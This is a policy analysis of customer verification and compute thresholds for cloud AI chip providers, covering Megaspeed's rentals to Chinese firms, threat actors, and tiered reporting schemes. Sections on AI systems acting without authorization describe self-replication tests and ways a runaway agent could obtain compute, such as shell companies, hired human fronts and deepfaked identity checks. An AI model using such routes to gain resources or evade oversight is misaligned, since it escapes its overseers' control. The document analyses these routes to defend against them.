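Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese technology firms. Customer verification can help establish who used the chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, but not whether any went to China.

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, and its Malaysian subsidiary soon bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company that was already under sanctions for supplying China's military, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported around 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, and Alibaba was among its customers, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Thairath Online. If each chip only matched an H100 and all could work on one job, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 25 days.

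US authorities began investigating in 2024. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and US agents and Singapore officials carried out a check in June, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Singapore opened its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs stresses in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Koh's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (2026) reports that the authorities found insufficient evidence against Huang, a former director, but are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

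Megaspeed denies breaking any export rules. It says inspections by the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has also said the smuggling claims have been debunked.

The public figures make it hard to be sure. Nvidia told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, but Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia also said it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records from November 2025 show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Those chips alone could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 11 weeks.

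Megaspeed knew that it was renting to Alibaba, and the rental was legal. The government didn't know Alibaba was the customer, mainly because no rule required Megaspeed to report it. But a reporting rule would have relied on Megaspeed, which is under investigation, to report truthfully. Checks on Megaspeed by the companies that sold or housed its chips would have been more valuable, because a two-year-old company with billions of dollars in orders and a Chinese gaming company as its former parent obviously warrants closer study.

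Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that sellers could uncover concealed owners by searching corporate filings and other public records. They rate this as moderately effective and warn that it works only as a screen before the sale. Officials need inspections or location checks to find out where the chips are a year later. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that outside auditors check how much capacity a cloud company provides to its customers, which would suit a provider that officials don't trust. The United States has no system yet for accrediting such auditors.

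### What rivals can do without renting

Chinese companies also have compute at home. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data center capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. These totals don't show how much of that capacity is suitable for training. AsiaOne reports that Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, while Alibaba and ByteDance plan to spend more on their own chips.

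The switch to domestic chips will be difficult, because Chinese chip production can't keep up with demand. Sources told Reuters they expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. If domestic chips were a good substitute, the companies could spend the money on those instead. A provider's power to refuse a Chinese customer therefore matters for now, but it will matter less if Chinese factories catch up.

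Smuggling may involve more chips than the largest known rental business. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips reached China in violation of export controls in 2025, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). Even the low estimate is more than twice what Megaspeed imported in its first three years. Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's share price falls, estimates that Chinese users account for about 20 percent of Nvidia's chip sales, through illegal diversion and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. That figure doesn't separate smuggled chips from those in foreign data centers.

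A developer can also do less of the work itself through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Z.AI delayed its GLM-5.5 model, which it had planned to release in November, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their safeguards, according to The Business Times. A compute provider might see the training job, but it would not know where the training data came from.

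These sources don't allow a reliable estimate of how much of China's frontier training happens on rented foreign chips. Moonshot may do half or more of its frontier training on such chips, while a company with large data centers in China probably needs them less. A government that used providers' records to estimate China's total compute would greatly underestimate it.

### Criminal and terrorist groups

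In late November 2026, renting an Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.19 per hour, according to an index cited by The Business Times. A B300 does the work of about two and a half H100s, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 33 million chip-hours and cost around $235 million. That covers only chip rental for one successful run. The developer also needs data, skilled staff and compute for earlier experiments.

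Few non-state groups have had that much money to spare. The 9/11 Commission put the cost of the 2001 attacks at $400,000 to $500,000, which would pay for about a five-hundredth of the run. The Islamic State was an exception, with a 2014 income that the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation in London estimated at roughly $1 billion to $1.9 billion. But that money came largely from taxes, oil and confiscations in the territory it held, where it also had to pay for an army and an administration.

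Criminals have more cash. Ransomware victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, but one gang would need almost a fifth of that total for a single run. It would then have to persuade a provider to reserve tens of thousands of chips for a customer with no business history. CoreWeave and its lenders would ask about a new customer's finances in any case.

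Such a training run would also be a poor use of the money, because a group that wants help with fraud or a weapon can misuse a finished model with little compute. Unlike these groups, North Korea could pay for several such runs with the cryptocurrency its hackers have stolen. But it belongs with the rival states, and US export rules already treat it as one.

A frontier-training threshold therefore does almost nothing against terrorists and ordinary criminals, so proposals that cite these groups to justify one are citing the wrong threat.

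### Start-ups and AI systems acting without authorization

A new AI company is more likely than a criminal gang to place a frontier-scale order. Reflection AI and xAI both placed orders at or near that scale, and neither hid its name from its provider. But a government may not know that a company it has barely heard of now has enough compute to matter for AI governance.

A start-up that can spend $235 million on one run usually has well-known investors, so the press may report on it before the provider does. The provider can still add the size and date of the order and name owners whom press releases never mentioned. As a cautionary example, Megaspeed grew from a new company into one of Asia's biggest chip buyers within about two years, while officials were still trying to establish whom it served.

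For AI systems acting without authorization, the evidence comes from tests rather than actual rentals. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute used a set of tasks called RepliBench to test the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission. The best models could start servers at cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks. Models have improved greatly since, so this result is a poor guide to today's models.

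An AI system acting to keep itself running would need money and an account, but not necessarily many chips, since a model can run on a single server. Identity checks could hinder it if they covered small accounts, but not if they applied only to customers renting compute at frontier scale. A system inside an AI company might also use its developer's account. The provider would then see a customer it had already verified, and only the developer could tell that nobody had approved the job.

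### Which groups a threshold can reach

A threshold around 10²⁶ FLOP can reach companies from rival states and start-ups that rent compute, but not the other groups unless they begin to behave very differently. The ratings below are judgments based on the cases and costs above.

| Actor | Likelihood of renting at frontier scale | Value of verification by the provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies from rival states | High until now; lower if export controls hold or domestic chips improve | High, if providers trace parent companies and resale |
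| Military-linked institutes | Very low; their documented rentals are small | None at a training threshold; moderate if providers screen every order and ask resellers about their customers |
| Terrorist groups | Close to zero | Negligible at a training threshold |
| Criminal groups | Very low; a few might have the money but have cheaper options | Negligible at a training threshold |
| Unknown start-ups | Moderate; few can afford it, but those that can have good reason to rent first | High, because the government may have no other early record |
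| AI systems acting without authorization | Very low on present evidence, but uncertain | Low at a training threshold; possibly useful on small accounts |

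## Deciding which providers and customers to cover, and what to ask them

It makes sense to decide which providers to cover by how much compute each could supply to one customer. Covering only Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle would have missed most of the large Chinese rentals on public record, because smaller companies such as Nscale, Speedmatrix and Megaspeed supplied the chips. But many of the firms that rent out servers are small businesses that could never host a frontier training run, and a scheme that covered every firm would include them too.

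### Which providers to cover

Egan and Heim would apply their scheme to any provider with enough AI chips for a customer to exceed the compute threshold. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 82 million H100-hours, so a provider would need about 9,300 H100s to complete one within a year. A company with 2,000 H100s would need more than four and a half years, so a regulator interested only in frontier training could leave it out. A regulator enforcing export controls would have to cover it, because the limit in the November 2026 rule is roughly 750 H100s.

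A capacity test covers the specialist AI clouds, and it should, because CoreWeave, Fluidstack and SpaceX are among the seven main suppliers of OpenAI and Anthropic. Egan and Heim expected the cost of compliance to fall on companies with the resources of Microsoft or Oracle. A two-year-old cloud company may have no compliance staff, but it also has few very large customers and could pay an outside firm to check them.

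Resellers are harder to cover. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' identification programs, and required them to drop a reseller within 30 days if they knew it had not fixed a problem. Mayer Brown's *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) compares this to banks passing their duties to financial technology partners, and notes that resellers generally don't track who their customers are. The provider would have received the reseller's written procedures, but not its customer list. That is a reasonable compromise for thousands of small accounts, but for an order the size of a frontier cluster, the reseller should have to name the end customer to the company running the chips, which should do its own check.

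Colocation sites rent out space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own chips. The 2024 proposal probably would not have covered them, because it defined a covered service as one that supplies computing resources. A site's owner knows its tenant and how much power the tenant draws, but has no contract with the tenant's customers, so the duty to verify those customers belongs with whoever runs the chips. Requiring sites to name their large tenants would be simpler, and would still help a regulator find chip operators that had not come forward.

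Marketplaces for idle chips match owners of spare machines with people who want to rent them. Those machines are often in different places, and Egan and Heim point out that developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections, so marketplaces are poorly suited to training frontier models. A verification scheme aimed at frontier models can ignore marketplaces until they offer such clusters. If a government also wants checks on small accounts, the platform should do them, because someone renting out eight spare chips lacks the means to check customers and has little reason to.

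State-funded supercomputers usually give researchers time based on a written proposal, so their operators already know the project and the people behind it. Covering these supercomputers would take little extra work. It would also make the scheme more credible to other governments, which may care more about a state laboratory than about a start-up. Egan and Heim mention Japan's supercomputers as one reason to seek Japan's cooperation.

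Existing law may limit what a government can cover at first. Egan and Heim thought that the 2021 executive order might be enough to cover cloud companies, but that a president would probably need to grant new authority to cover hardware suppliers and in-house use.

### Foreign customers, listed parents or everyone above a level

To identify foreign customers, a provider under the U.S. Department of Commerce proposal would have had to determine whether each customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons". It could not have simply accepted a customer's claim to be American, but would have had to use reasonable diligence to establish who the customer was. An American customer would therefore have gone through much of the identity check before being exempted, and the government would have had no record of it.

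The exemption was wide because "US person" included any company organized under US law and anyone located in the United States. A rule that covers only foreign customers can help with export controls and with tracing foreign hackers. But it doesn't give the government the information it would need to list domestic frontier developers, notice a sudden jump in how much computing power one of them rents, check that developer's filings with a regulator, or identify who was using the chips behind a domestic accident. These are large omissions because OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI are all American.

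Under the two export rules of 2026, the location of a customer's parent company also matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on selling certain chips to China, requires the exporter to list remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. For a data center in Shanghai, that could mean nearly every customer. The November rule applies a similar test to data centers outside China. Both rules require the provider to question customers from every country, since it may not be apparent that a company has a Chinese parent unless the provider asks.

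Egan and Heim's approach selects customers for verification by how much compute they use, which the provider already knows. The provider still records nationality, but it doesn't determine who is verified. The drawback is that domestic companies have to answer questions even when nobody suspects them of anything, though few of them use compute at frontier scale.

The table applies the three approaches to four imaginary customers.

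| Customer | Commerce proposal, 2024 | Rule of November 2026 | Egan and Heim, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American start-up renting 20,000 H100s in Virginia for 180 days | Identity check, then exempt | Nothing | Full file |
| French laboratory placing the same order | Identity check; a report if the model could aid cyberattacks | Nothing | Full file |
| Student in Kenya renting one server from an American cloud | Identity check | Nothing | Nothing |
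| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company renting 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian cloud for 90 days | Nothing, unless the cloud resells an American service | Ownership check and a license | Nothing; the order is too small |

No column covers both the start-up and the subsidiary, so a government that wants to oversee frontier development and enforce export controls needs two triggers. A provider could ask all customers above the lower, export-control limit to state where they and their ultimate parents are headquartered. It would then build a full file only on customers that are linked to listed countries or exceed the frontier threshold.

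### Subsidiaries, joint ventures and universities

A form about beneficial owners can miss a parent company. Suppose a Delaware subsidiary belongs to a listed Chinese company in which no individual owns 25 percent. The provider might record only the person who runs the subsidiary, perhaps a manager living in California. The form would then be accurate but show no link to China. The provider therefore needs to ask separately about the ultimate parent, which the American rules on chip sales already take into account.

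A joint venture may not have a single ultimate parent. If an American and a Chinese company each own half of a venture headquartered in Singapore, the parent test gives no obvious answer. The provider should record who both partners are, who appoints the managers, and who will receive the trained model. Who receives the model matters most, because even a partner with a small stake can obtain a copy. Unless the contract rules that out, the provider should treat the venture as belonging to the riskier partner.

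Universities have no shareholders, so questions about ownership reveal little. Providers learn more by asking which department will use the chips, who leads the project and who is paying. One of Egan and Heim's risk factors is a director or senior manager who is currently affiliated with a research institution from a country of concern. At a university, this factor could flag many professors with ordinary joint appointments. Screening the university's name is more reliable where officials have already listed it, as with Northwestern Polytechnical University.

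### Customers that sublet

Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate anyone subletting the compute "where relevant". The export rules are firmer. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that under the January rule, the company receiving the chips must vet both its customers and its users. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the November rule applies to compute supplied "to or for" a company from a listed country, so contracting through an intermediary does not avoid it.

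A designer has to decide what counts as subletting compute. The 2024 proposal's test for infrastructure as a service is whether the consumer can run software "that is not predefined". That test would cover a subtenant with access to a server but not someone using a chatbot.

A customer that sublets should have to name each subtenant above the threshold, and the provider should open a file on each one. If the customer refuses, the provider can count all the compute as the customer's own and ask it to account for the whole amount. A reseller with many small clients could easily do so, but one passing the entire cluster to a single hidden client would have to refuse or lie.

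### An AI agent as the customer

Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire compute, for example to copy itself. They would require anyone who obtains compute to be a legitimate legal entity, in practice a person or organization that can sign a contract and be held to it in court. An AI agent does not qualify, but it can order compute on behalf of a company, as an employee would, and the company is then the customer.

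This requirement is easier to get around than it sounds. In many places, people can register a company online within days, and an agent with money could pay someone to lend their name. The company would be a legal entity with no human in charge. Providers should also speak to a named person who has authority to commit the company. A video call may not be enough. Avellar and Grunewald warn that real-time deepfakes could replace the live video in a remote inspection of a data center, and deepfakes could also be used to fool an identity check.

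A provider can insist on meeting in person before filling an order for 20,000 chips, but this would be unreasonable for a single server, which may be all a runaway agent needs. Egan and Heim suggest combining their scheme with light identity checks on all cloud accounts, and the rule about legal entities would be more useful in those checks.

### What goes in the file

Most of the file is easy to assemble. Companies already hold much of this information for their banks, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team that wants to know whether the customer can pay. The table combines Egan and Heim's proposed list with Avellar and Grunewald's, and includes some ways to check each part.

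| Part of the file | What the customer supplies | How the provider can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company | Legal name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, articles of association | Government registries |
| People in charge | Directors, board members and senior managers | Registry filings, sanctions and export-control lists |
| Owners | Shareholdings, parent companies and subsidiaries; each beneficial owner's name, aliases, birth date, nationality, home address and ID number | Identity documents, corporate filings, commercial databases |
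| Source of funds | Who is paying, and where the money comes from | Accounts, loan agreements, investors' confirmation |
| Purpose | What the chips are for, and where the work will take place | The company's line of business, and later its pattern of use |
| Other users | Anyone who will sublet the compute | Contracts, and a separate file on each large subtenant |
| Declarations | A statement that the work is not for the military or for weapons of mass destruction | Hardly at all, though a false statement may help a later prosecution |

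Avellar and Grunewald wrote their procedure for companies exporting chips, but a cloud company could follow the same steps. It would collect the documents and screen the names against five US government lists, which cover sanctioned parties, military users and companies subject to special export restrictions. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using commercial platforms to trace corporate links, because doing it by hand takes so long. The cloud company would then sign a standard form stating that it had screened the customer, verified the owners and resolved any warning signs.

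Their "Medium" rating for these enhanced checks means that the checks give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor can get around them. The main weakness is that a platform with incomplete or outdated records may miss a well-hidden owner. Audits of whether companies have done the checks properly also get a "Medium".

Comparing the stated purpose with the customer's line of business is rated only "Low", meaning a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. The customer declares its business and what it plans to run. An auditor, ideally one who knows the country, compares this with registry filings, annual reports and financial statements. A biology laboratory ordering an unusual amount of compute would stand out, for example, but an adversary can set up or buy a company whose business justifies the order. These ratings are the judgments of Avellar and Grunewald, who did not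 test the methods. The "Low" rating seems right for AI because so many kinds of company now have a plausible reason to train a model.

Visiting the customer helps, but people can also stage what inspectors see. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already left. During an inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

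The provider also needs a plan for customers it can't verify. The 2024 proposal called for written procedures on when to refuse an account, what to allow while checks continue, when to close an account, and what redress to offer a customer that could not prove its identity. Mayer Brown notes that banks typically restrict an account if they open it before finishing the checks. A compute provider could similarly release only a few hundred chips until the checks are finished. The proposal would have had providers keep their records for two years after an account closed, compared with five at a bank. Two years is short for tracing incidents, because a model can stay in use longer.

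### One order from start to finish

Ferncliff Robotics is an invented Delaware company that makes warehouse robots. It has 60 employees and had $6 million in revenue last year. It asks a cloud company in Virginia for 20,000 H100s for 180 days. That is 86.4 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and would cost $259 million at $3 per chip-hour. A Chinese AI developer has secretly gained control of Ferncliff and wants the chips to train a language model, but Ferncliff tells the cloud company it will train a model that lets robots plan their movements from video.

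Based on what Ferncliff declares, the 2024 proposal would have exempted it as an American company with an American owner. The November 2026 rule also appears not to apply, because the chips are already in Virginia. Only a rule covering everyone above a compute threshold would require a full file on it.

Ferncliff has existed for six years, its registry entry matches its documents, and its directors are real people. Nobody involved is on a US list, because the lists contain only parties officials already know about, and the developer took care to avoid them.

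The ownership check comes closer. The founder holds 40 percent, an American investor 20 percent, and two funds, one in Singapore and one in the Cayman Islands, 20 percent each. Ferncliff's declaration lists only the founder, since no other shareholder reaches 25 percent. But one person controls both funds, so the form should also list that person, with a combined 40 percent. The provider's database lists a controller for the Singapore fund but none for the Cayman fund, so it reports no connection. Recording this result as "no match" would make the file look clean, while "controller unknown" would show readers where the check failed.

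The funding also looks odd. The order costs 43 times Ferncliff's annual revenue, and a Singapore trading company that owns no shares in Ferncliff will make the first payment. Egan and Heim treat an unclear source of funding as a reason to demand an explanation and potentially withhold compute. Ferncliff produces a genuine loan agreement. The lender got its money from the Chinese developer, but the provider has no power to inspect the lender's accounts.

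The line-of-business check has a mixed result. Robot makers do train models, but Ferncliff trained its largest published model on 300 chips for a month. Ferncliff says its investors want it to expand quickly, an explanation a real start-up might also give.

A careful provider would withhold the chips until it knew who controlled the Cayman fund and where the lender's money came from. But it could lose a $259 million contract by waiting, and every document it has seen is authentic. Suppose the provider approves the order on the condition that Ferncliff does not sublet and reports any change of ownership.

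The provider then sees one large, steady job across all 20,000 chips, which could be training either a robot model or a language model. If the developer is careless, its engineers will connect from China or move large amounts of data there, both of which Egan and Heim list as warning signs. If it is careful, they will work through Ferncliff's office in Delaware, and the provider may notice nothing for all 180 days. The first sign that verification had failed might then be that the Chinese developer releases a model its known chips could not have trained, or that Ferncliff has no new robot model to show for its $259 million.

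Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the compute supplied. Such an audit would correctly show that Ferncliff had received 86.4 million chip-hours, but not who controlled Ferncliff. An audit of the customer checks would be more useful, because it could reveal the unanswered questions about the Cayman fund and the lender. If it took place before the chips were handed over, it could still stop the order.

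## Setting tiers of scrutiny by amount of compute

A careful provider might spend weeks checking Ferncliff, the invented robot maker, and a $259 million order would easily pay for that. The same work on a student renting one server would cost far more than the rental. Most proposals therefore scale the checks to the amount of compute. Egan and Heim suggest light identity checks on every account and full due diligence only above a threshold. They also warn that a threshold low enough to catch every AI model would bring in too much information to be useful.

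US chip controls have used volume in this way before. The AI Diffusion Rule, which never took practical effect, included a license exception with a yearly limit on computing power. JD Supra, a legal publisher, reports that exporters using the exception would have had to notify the government before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP (about 200 H100s) or more.

### Counting the operations

To place a customer in a tier, the provider multiplies four numbers:

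FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. For 10,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, the sum is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At the same utilization, one chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $208 million at $3 per hour. The earlier conversions used 34 percent utilization, which gives 82 million chip-hours and about $245 million. Both assumptions are reasonable. Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024, but dividing the model's total operations by all the chip-hours Meta reported gives about 35 percent. Providers bill for all the hours, including those when the job has stalled.

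The choice of peak speed matters more. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Nvidia's advertised speeds double again with "sparsity", a technique that skips some multiplications by zero and that developers rarely use in large training runs. The table applies different assumptions to the same order of 10,000 chips for 90 days.

| Assumption | FLOP from the order | Chip-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP | Rental at $3 per hour |
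| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit, 34 percent utilization | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 82 million | $245 million |
| 16-bit, 40 percent utilization | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 69 million | $208 million |
| 8-bit, 40 percent utilization | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 35 million | $104 million |
| 16-bit, full peak speed | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 28 million | $83 million |
| 8-bit, full peak speed | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 14 million | $42 million |
| 8-bit with sparsity, full peak speed | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 7 million | $21 million |

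The highest result is twelve times the lowest, and the order exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in two rows but not in the other four. Specialists' estimates differ too. Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. At the 16-bit speed used here, those chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so their figure seems to assume a slower chip.

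A law that specifies only a number of operations therefore leaves the other inputs open to dispute. A regulator can avoid most of these disputes by fixing the inputs and publishing the threshold in chip-hours. For example, it could set the threshold at 70 million H100-hours and count each B300-hour as 2.5 H100-hours. Customers would then know in advance whether they would reach the threshold, and providers could calculate the total from the hours they billed.

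Avellar and Grunewald would use measured utilization where the provider has it and a default value where it does not. The default is better for sorting customers into tiers, even when measurements exist, because a customer could otherwise delay its checks by disputing the measurements. Measurements are more useful later, when a regulator wants to know how much compute a developer used.

The main drawback of a fixed conversion is that it doesn't account for precision. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the training of its V3 model in 2024. A developer that does the same on rented H100s can get up to twice as many operations from each billed hour.

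### Total operations or chips held at once

A threshold can count the operations a customer performs over time or the capacity it holds at any moment. Avellar and Grunewald match operation counts to rules about training runs, and capacity to limits on how much compute a provider may supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose capacity for its November 2026 rule, with a limit of 12,000,000 TPP.

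That limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips. Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, without sparsity, and multiplying by 16 bits gives about 15,800 TPP per chip. The figure of 750 used earlier comes from rounding the speed up to 1,000 trillion. The 8-bit speed gives the same result, because the chip is twice as fast on numbers half as long.

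The number of chips within the limit depends on the type of chip. The agency's January 2026 rule covers chips rated below 21,000 TPP, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. For chips at that ceiling, the limit would be about 570. For B300s, it is only about 200, because TPP uses whichever precision gives the highest score and the B300 is especially fast on 4-bit numbers. Those 200 chips do about as much 8-bit work as 500 H100s, so the limit becomes stricter as chipmakers improve low-precision arithmetic.

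Over a year, 760 H100s at 40 percent utilization would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act adds duties for developers. A customer at the 760-chip limit would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

The two kinds of trigger can rank customers in opposite orders. Suppose one customer rents 700 H100s for three years and another rents 5,000 for two weeks. The first performs about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, eleven times as many as the second, but only the second rents more than 12,000,000 TPP.

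The provider knows the capacity before the customer starts work, and using it as a trigger requires no assumption about utilization. But a capacity trigger treats a two-week experiment the same as a two-year lease, and it doesn't indicate how large a model the customer could have trained.

A count of operations is closer to what a government wants to know about training, but the total is known only after much of the computing is done, and the count needs a time limit. Without a time limit, a customer that steadily used 3,000 H100s would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three years, although it could not have trained a frontier model in a commercially sensible time. The count also restarts when a customer moves to another provider, so the provider needs to record the rate of computing as well, as Heim and colleagues recommend.

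The 2023 executive order used both measures. Its capacity threshold applied only to clusters whose machines were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, which excluded chips connected too slowly to train one large model together.

### A three-tier scheme

The lowest tier should include every account that rents AI chips. The provider checks that the customer is a real person or legal entity, takes a traceable payment method and screens the name against sanctions lists. Large providers already collect most of this information. The tier gives investigators a starting point after an accident, and no other tier would include a military-linked university renting 16 chips.

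It is simplest to start the second tier at the export rule's limit, which many providers outside the United States already have to watch for. A customer at that limit, renting 760 H100s at $3 per chip-hour, pays about $1.7 million a month, so answering some questions is a small added burden. The provider asks for the customer's ultimate parent company, its purpose and any plans to sublet. This tier doesn't need a separate count of operations, because a customer that stays below 760 chips cannot reach even 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

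Egan and Heim suggested starting the top tier at the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the strongest models at the time. Only a handful of models would have exceeded that threshold. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in any 12 months is a reasonable starting point now, since a new company can still rent that much compute and a regulator can explain the number by citing the 2023 order.

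A threshold based only on total compute would miss the earlier order for 20,000 H100s over 90 days, which is about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilization. The top tier therefore also needs a capacity trigger. It could be set at roughly 250 million TPP, the combined rating of about 16,000 H100s, which could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. Few customers would book that many chips for only a few days, so this trigger should rarely flag customers it isn't meant for.

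| Tier | Who is in it | What the provider does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Every account renting AI chips | Basic identity check and sanctions screening |
| 2 | Customers holding more than 12 million TPP at once (about 760 H100s) | Asks about the ultimate parent, purpose and subletting; opens a full file if there is a link to a listed country |
| 3 | Customers using 10²⁶ FLOP in any 12 months, or holding more than 250 million TPP at once (about 16,000 H100s) | Opens a full file, does enhanced due diligence and reports to the government before handing over the chips |

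The provider should set a customer's tier on the day the contract is signed, based on how much compute the contract allows. Egan and Heim note that customers usually have to request thousands of chips in advance, so the provider has time to act. For customers that add capacity gradually, the provider also needs to keep a running total of their compute.

Ferncliff's order for 20,000 chips over 180 days would be in the top tier on both tests. AWS's largest standard reservation, if it consists of 2,048 H100s, would be in the second tier. A block of 512 H100s would stay in the first.

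The exact numbers are debatable. The second and third tiers are set far apart, by a factor of about 20 in capacity, because each extra boundary gives customers another threshold to stay under and providers another rule to learn.

### Warning levels and the two expected clusters

For customers whose total compute needs are unclear, Egan and Heim propose warnings when usage reaches certain levels, such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The provider can then start its checks early, but it must cut off access if it has not finished them when the customer reaches the threshold.

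The time a warning gives a provider depends on the size of the customer's cluster. With 16,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, a customer takes about 90 days to reach half of 10²⁶ FLOP and about 145 days to reach 80 percent, which leaves the provider another 36 days before the threshold. With 100,000 H100s, the provider would have less than six days after the 80 percent warning, and with a million, about 14 hours. Warnings therefore suit customers that grow gradually, but if a customer starts with a huge cluster, the provider has to finish its checks before any of the chips are switched on.

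Egan and Heim expect customers either to exceed the threshold from the start or never to come close, because frontier developers use orders of magnitude more compute than most other customers. If they are right, the exact threshold hardly matters, and a provider will seldom have to interrupt a customer's work partway through.

No public dataset shows how compute use varies among cloud customers, but the rentals described earlier allow a rough test. The table gives estimates of how much computation each customer could do in 12 months, or in the contract period if shorter, at 40 percent utilization.

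| Customer | Compute rented or sought | Multiple of 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shenzhen University | About 9,300 chip-hours | 0.0001 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 16 H200s for seven months | 0.001 |
| Institute of the University of Science and Technology of China | 4,000 A100s | 0.16 |
| Tencent, in Indonesia | Equivalent of 15,000 H100s | 1.9 |
| Reflection AI | Equivalent of 45,000 H100s | 5.7 |
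| Anthropic, end of 2025 | Equivalent of 1.19 million H100s | 150 |

None of the six is between the 50 percent warning and the threshold, which fits the prediction. But the customers don't form two clear clusters. The widest gap is between the two universities at the top and the institute, well below the threshold. Tencent would have been in the warning zone if it had rented half as many chips in Indonesia. The six are also a poor sample of everyone who rents chips, because they are customers that attracted journalists' attention. CoreWeave's accounts, where two customers supplied about two thirds of quarterly revenue, fit the prediction better, though they cover only one company and show revenue rather than compute.

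The prediction may also become less accurate over time. Egan and Heim expected training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months, bringing more developers under the scheme. Customers far below a fixed threshold in 2023 would gradually move into the warning zone.

Providers already have the data to show how many customers would fall into each tier. Heim and colleagues suggest giving regulators aggregate, anonymous statistics on compute use. Before setting the tiers, a regulator could ask each large provider for the number of customers in each band, without names. If hundreds of companies used between 8,000 and 16,000 H100s, the regulator could move the boundary or hire more staff.

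### Where the count can mislead

Billed compute includes everything a customer runs, including failed attempts and tests. Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times the compute used in the training itself. A customer that has used 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter to half of that. This overestimate is fairly harmless for customer verification, because it makes the check happen earlier. It would be serious if a regulator treated billed compute as proof that a developer had trained a model above a legal threshold and failed to report it.

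If developers learn to train models well across distant buildings, a provider that counts compute by building will undercount. It should count by customer and combine accounts with the same owner, much as the export rule adds up linked data centers. It is harder to tell whether chips at two different providers are training the same model. Heim and colleagues point out that providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and that the amount and timing of this traffic can suggest that outside machines are taking part.

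American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began dividing their cash among days and accounts to avoid being reported. US law makes this a crime, called structuring, even if the money was obtained legally. A compute customer could similarly divide its work among accounts, companies or providers. Egan and Heim expect each provider to detect one customer posing as several, much as it already does to stop people from getting around its terms of service. To detect a customer who divides work among providers, someone has to compare the providers' records, which raises competition-law questions.

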